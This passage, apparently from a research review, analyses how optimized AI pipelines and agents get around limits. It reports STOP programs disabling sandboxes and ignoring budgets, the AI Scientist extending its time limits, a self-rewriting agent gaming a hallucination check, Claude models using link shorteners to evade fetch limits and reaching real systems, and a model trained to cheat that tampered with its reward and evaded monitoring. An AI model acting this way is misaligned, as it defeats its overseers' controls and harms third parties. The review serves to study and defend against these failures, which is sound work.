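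Goal pursuit has three levels, from weakest to strongest: exploiting the metric, planning toward the metric, and having an objective that persists after the task ends. Most of the findings are at the first level or below it.

| Finding | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA's prompts for the three exploitable metrics | Metric exploitation | The optimizer found the exploit, and the model only had to follow instructions |
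| Gamed prompts from TextGrad and PrefPO | Metric exploitation | The prompt changed the task to make passing easier |
| Weaker refusals after AFlow's search, added notes or retraining | None | The pipeline became more compliant, with no sign of an aim of its own |
| Unsafe tools | None | The agent was careless |
| Manipulated feedback | None by itself | Any aim in the prompt came from the attacker |
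| Agents that followed past ratings | Possibly planning toward the metric | Some responses compared actions by the ratings they had earned |

The sycophancy prompt goes a little beyond the usual exploit because it begins by telling the model to "maximize reward". A model that took that line as its goal might look for other ways to raise the score. But the rest of the prompt is a fixed procedure, which a model can follow without planning.

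The agents with ratings in their memory come closest to planning toward the metric. The agent that issued a refund when a customer had asked only about the exchange policy may have done so for the effect on its rating. If so, it was pursuing an outcome beyond answering the customer, which makes it a goal-pursuing configuration. Models can weigh ratings explicitly. In the gunshot case, Claude Sonnet 4 noted in its explanation that advice to go to the emergency room had received low ratings in the past, but gave it anyway because the user's life was in danger.

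Other agents may have copied the most successful past action, which takes no planning. Changing which actions earn high ratings, without changing the old examples, would help distinguish copying from planning. The researchers also supplied the memories in the main test, so the experiment does not show that an optimizer would produce such an agent. But a text-only optimizer could produce one if it wrote past actions and their ratings into the prompt.

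No experiment found an objective that outlasts the task. The refund habit persisted from one customer to the next, but no report describes the agent acting to protect it from correction. The experiments could easily have missed such an objective, because none tested whether a pipeline behaves differently after selection ends.

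## Reports from open-ended searches and from agents in use

Searches over open code have produced some of the same failures as narrow searches. Because they can rewrite code, they have also sometimes rewritten the limits on their own search, which a pure prompt search cannot do.

### An optimizer that improved itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program they call an improver. It takes a task, a starting solution and a scoring function, asks a language model for better solutions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is itself code, the researchers gave it its own source code to improve. Each version's score was

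û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

where I is the improver, D is a set of tasks, s is a task's starting solution, u is its scoring function and L is the language model. In other words, an improver is as good as the solutions it produces, averaged over the tasks.

The search could rewrite any part of the improver, including its prompt and loops, but not the model, tasks or scoring functions. Scores on a pattern-finding puzzle rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models. GPT-4 often wrote improvers that keep a list of the best attempts and build on them, so these programs are optimizers in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, with the requested task as their objective.

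Each improver had a budget of calls to the model and the scoring function. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the budgets, most programs kept to them at first. But programs that ignored the budgets scored better, so the search selected them. Revisions also tended to drop the budget instructions from the improver's text, "for simplification". At least one proposal tried to raise its own budget.

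The researchers gave no rate for these events, but they measured how often the models tried to turn off a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. A setting in the improver's code controlled the sandbox. GPT-4 turned it off, or otherwise ran code outside it, in 0.42 per cent of 10,000 independent proposals, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.12 per cent. A warning not to change the setting didn't lower the rates, which were then 0.46 and 0.17 per cent, though neither increase was statistically significant. Comments in the code typically gave efficiency as the reason for bypassing the sandbox.

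All the proposals came from the same starting program, without any selection, so this measures density directly. At a rate of 0.42 per cent, a search would have an 8 per cent chance of proposing at least one such program in 20 tries and a 22 per cent chance in 60. These figures are rough, because the test only checked for two telltale strings in the code, and both models are now very old.

One failure was a bug in the metric. Some programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring function calculated an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent.

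### Experiments that extended their own time limits

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that proposes machine-learning ideas, writes and runs the experiments, and writes up the results as a paper. The system mainly edits experiment code, so it is not strictly a pipeline optimizer, but it could also edit the script that ran its experiments.

In one run, the system's code kept relaunching itself until someone intervened. In another, it saved nearly a terabyte of network copies during training. When experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of making the code faster, and it occasionally imported unfamiliar libraries. No more precise frequencies are available. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the system, reports the same storage and time-limit events and still describes the sandboxing as minimal.

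According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, the system had a two-hour budget and its time limits were hardcoded. A hardcoded limit does little if the system can edit the code that contains it. A research system described in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) handles this better. Its coding agent can set its own time limit only up to a hard ceiling, and the system also caps storage.

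A careless programmer could easily have caused the runaway process or filled the disk. Extending the time limit looks more deliberate, but its apparent purpose was to finish the experiment, which is what the system was supposed to do.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents rewrite their own Python code, including their tools, prompts and workflow. The search keeps an archive of agents and favours as parents those that score well and have few descendants. In each of 80 rounds, an agent studies its own test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The underlying model stays frozen, and agents cannot change the archive or the rule for picking parents. On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, the share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

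An agent enters the archive only if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. The search therefore selects agents for their ability to keep modifying themselves, as well as for their coding skill.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but their coding benchmarks would not reveal every kind of damage. One of the improvements was to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. This resembles the ensemble that weakened refusals in AFlow's pipeline, and a benchmark of software repairs cannot show whether refusals weakened here too.

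In a side experiment on reducing hallucination, where a model makes things up, an agent gamed the check for hallucinations. It did so more often when the check was visible. Hiding the check helped, but a check the agent cannot influence protects better.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems whose modification procedure is itself editable. A designer can't rely on a limit inside that procedure unless something outside the system enforces it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, so a check before the run would miss those changes.

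### Which restrictions would have helped

The table shows which of the four restrictions would have put each event out of reach.

| Event | Reported frequency | Restriction that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| STOP: turning off the sandbox | 0.42% of GPT-4's proposals | Text-only tuning |
| STOP: exceeding the budget | No rate | A fixed topology that also fixes the number of calls |
| STOP: accuracy above 1,000% | No rate | A typed signature that specifies the array's shape |
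| AI Scientist: relaunching itself or filling the disk | One run each | A whitelist with no means of running new code |
| AI Scientist: extending the time limit | "In some cases" | The same whitelist |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: gaming the check | More often when the check was visible | None with certainty |

A fixed topology might not have protected the sandbox, because the optimizer can change a setting without changing any step or connection. The whitelist would have prevented the events with the AI Scientist, but it would also have made the system useless, since its job is to write and run new experiments. A time limit and a storage cap outside the system's control would have been more practical.

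Limiting the Darwin Gödel Machine to tuning text would have stopped it from changing the code around its model. But an optimizer can also game a check through instructions alone, as GEPA's prompts for the exploitable metrics show.

### Limits on agents in use

Companies that deploy agents often have less ambitious aims than the researchers behind these searches. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents, and interviewed 20 deployment teams. It found that practitioners make agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than through better algorithms. Fixed workflows, step limits and short tool lists are design choices of this kind. But a survey of how teams build agents cannot show whether more restricted agents misbehave less.

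There is more detail about failures in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October. The company sorted the actions of its Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
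- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, although some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

In the link-shortening cases, a whitelist and a typed signature could both have been in force without preventing the workaround, because Claude was allowed to use the fetch tool and a shortened link is still a valid web address. To prevent this, the tool itself would have to apply its limits to the page the link leads to.

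In another case, the task itself contributed to the problem. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, the model submitted a false tip. A tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented this, however the model interpreted its instructions.

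*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The earlier limit relied on the model to comply, while this one holds unless the model finds a way around it.

### When the stated limit was false

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three more serious incidents, which involved a different gap between a stated and an enforced limit. Models taking part in cybersecurity evaluations had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected, and they gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

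Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now recommends verifying that the sandbox is sealed, monitoring runs as they happen, and stating the limits in every prompt. The limits should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment, because if a claim is false, the model may conclude that the systems it has reached are part of the simulation.

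Anthropic also advises evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is unavailable. Similarly, in pipeline optimization, only a pipeline that cheats can score on a validation example with no legitimate solution. With ten such examples in a set of 100, cheating could add up to ten points, which is more than many of the differences between optimizers. Such defects can be common. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments, it flagged over 10 per cent for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

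To see what such defects can do, the company trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward function, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations.

The deliberately trained model comes closer to planning toward the metric than anything found in the narrow searches. Its behaviour came from its weights, which none of the four restrictions would change. Putting this model into a fixed pipeline could limit what it could reach, but it would still tend to cheat.

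### Rates from one in five to one in 120 million

A few reports do give counts, but the rates differ enormously.

| Event | Count | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposals in STOP that ran code outside the sandbox | 42 of 10,000 | 1 in 240 |
| Claude Mythos 5 test runs with unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Serious incidents in Anthropic's first scan of cybersecurity evaluations | 3 of 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
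| Serious incidents in Anthropic's wider scan | 4 of 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The second row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the last two from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the model had a hacking challenge, internet access by design and no cyber safeguards, so it could have gone too far in any run. The wider scan included many transcripts where it could not. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to pass the first stage. The scans also counted only incidents above a certain severity.

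*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's models, gives a rate of less than 0.01 per cent of completions for getting around restrictions. The rate per task can be higher, because a long task can require hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent per completion and the events were independent, a task with 500 completions would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one such event.

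Even a careful count can be too low. Anthropic's first scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

The incidents in these scans are also weak evidence of goal pursuit. Anthropic found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given, and in some cases they tried to end the task. They did not conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. They used unacceptable means to do what was asked, whereas a goal-pursuing configuration acts for some outcome beyond the request. This distinction matters little to the owners of the affected systems, though. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real.

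### The missing comparison

These reports do not establish that wide search spaces are more dangerous than narrow ones, because researchers are more likely to write up a program that extends its own time limit than one that runs for a week without incident. It is also unclear how many runs produced the AI Scientist's events, so they don't show how often such events occur.

Most of the reports also lack a matching run in a narrower search space. Zhang and colleagues came close by repeating their search with a fixed agent writing all the modifications. The gains in that run tapered off quickly, but the comparison measured coding performance, not unwanted behaviour.

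A proper comparison would be practical for some kinds of event. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a restriction halves a rate of 0.42 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experimenter would need about 11,000 proposals from each search space. Zelikman and colleagues generated close to that number for each model in 2023, and a proposal can be checked for a forbidden setting without running it. For an event as common as the one in the AISI test, about 190 runs in each space would be enough, but every run would need a secure sandbox and someone to review what the agent did.
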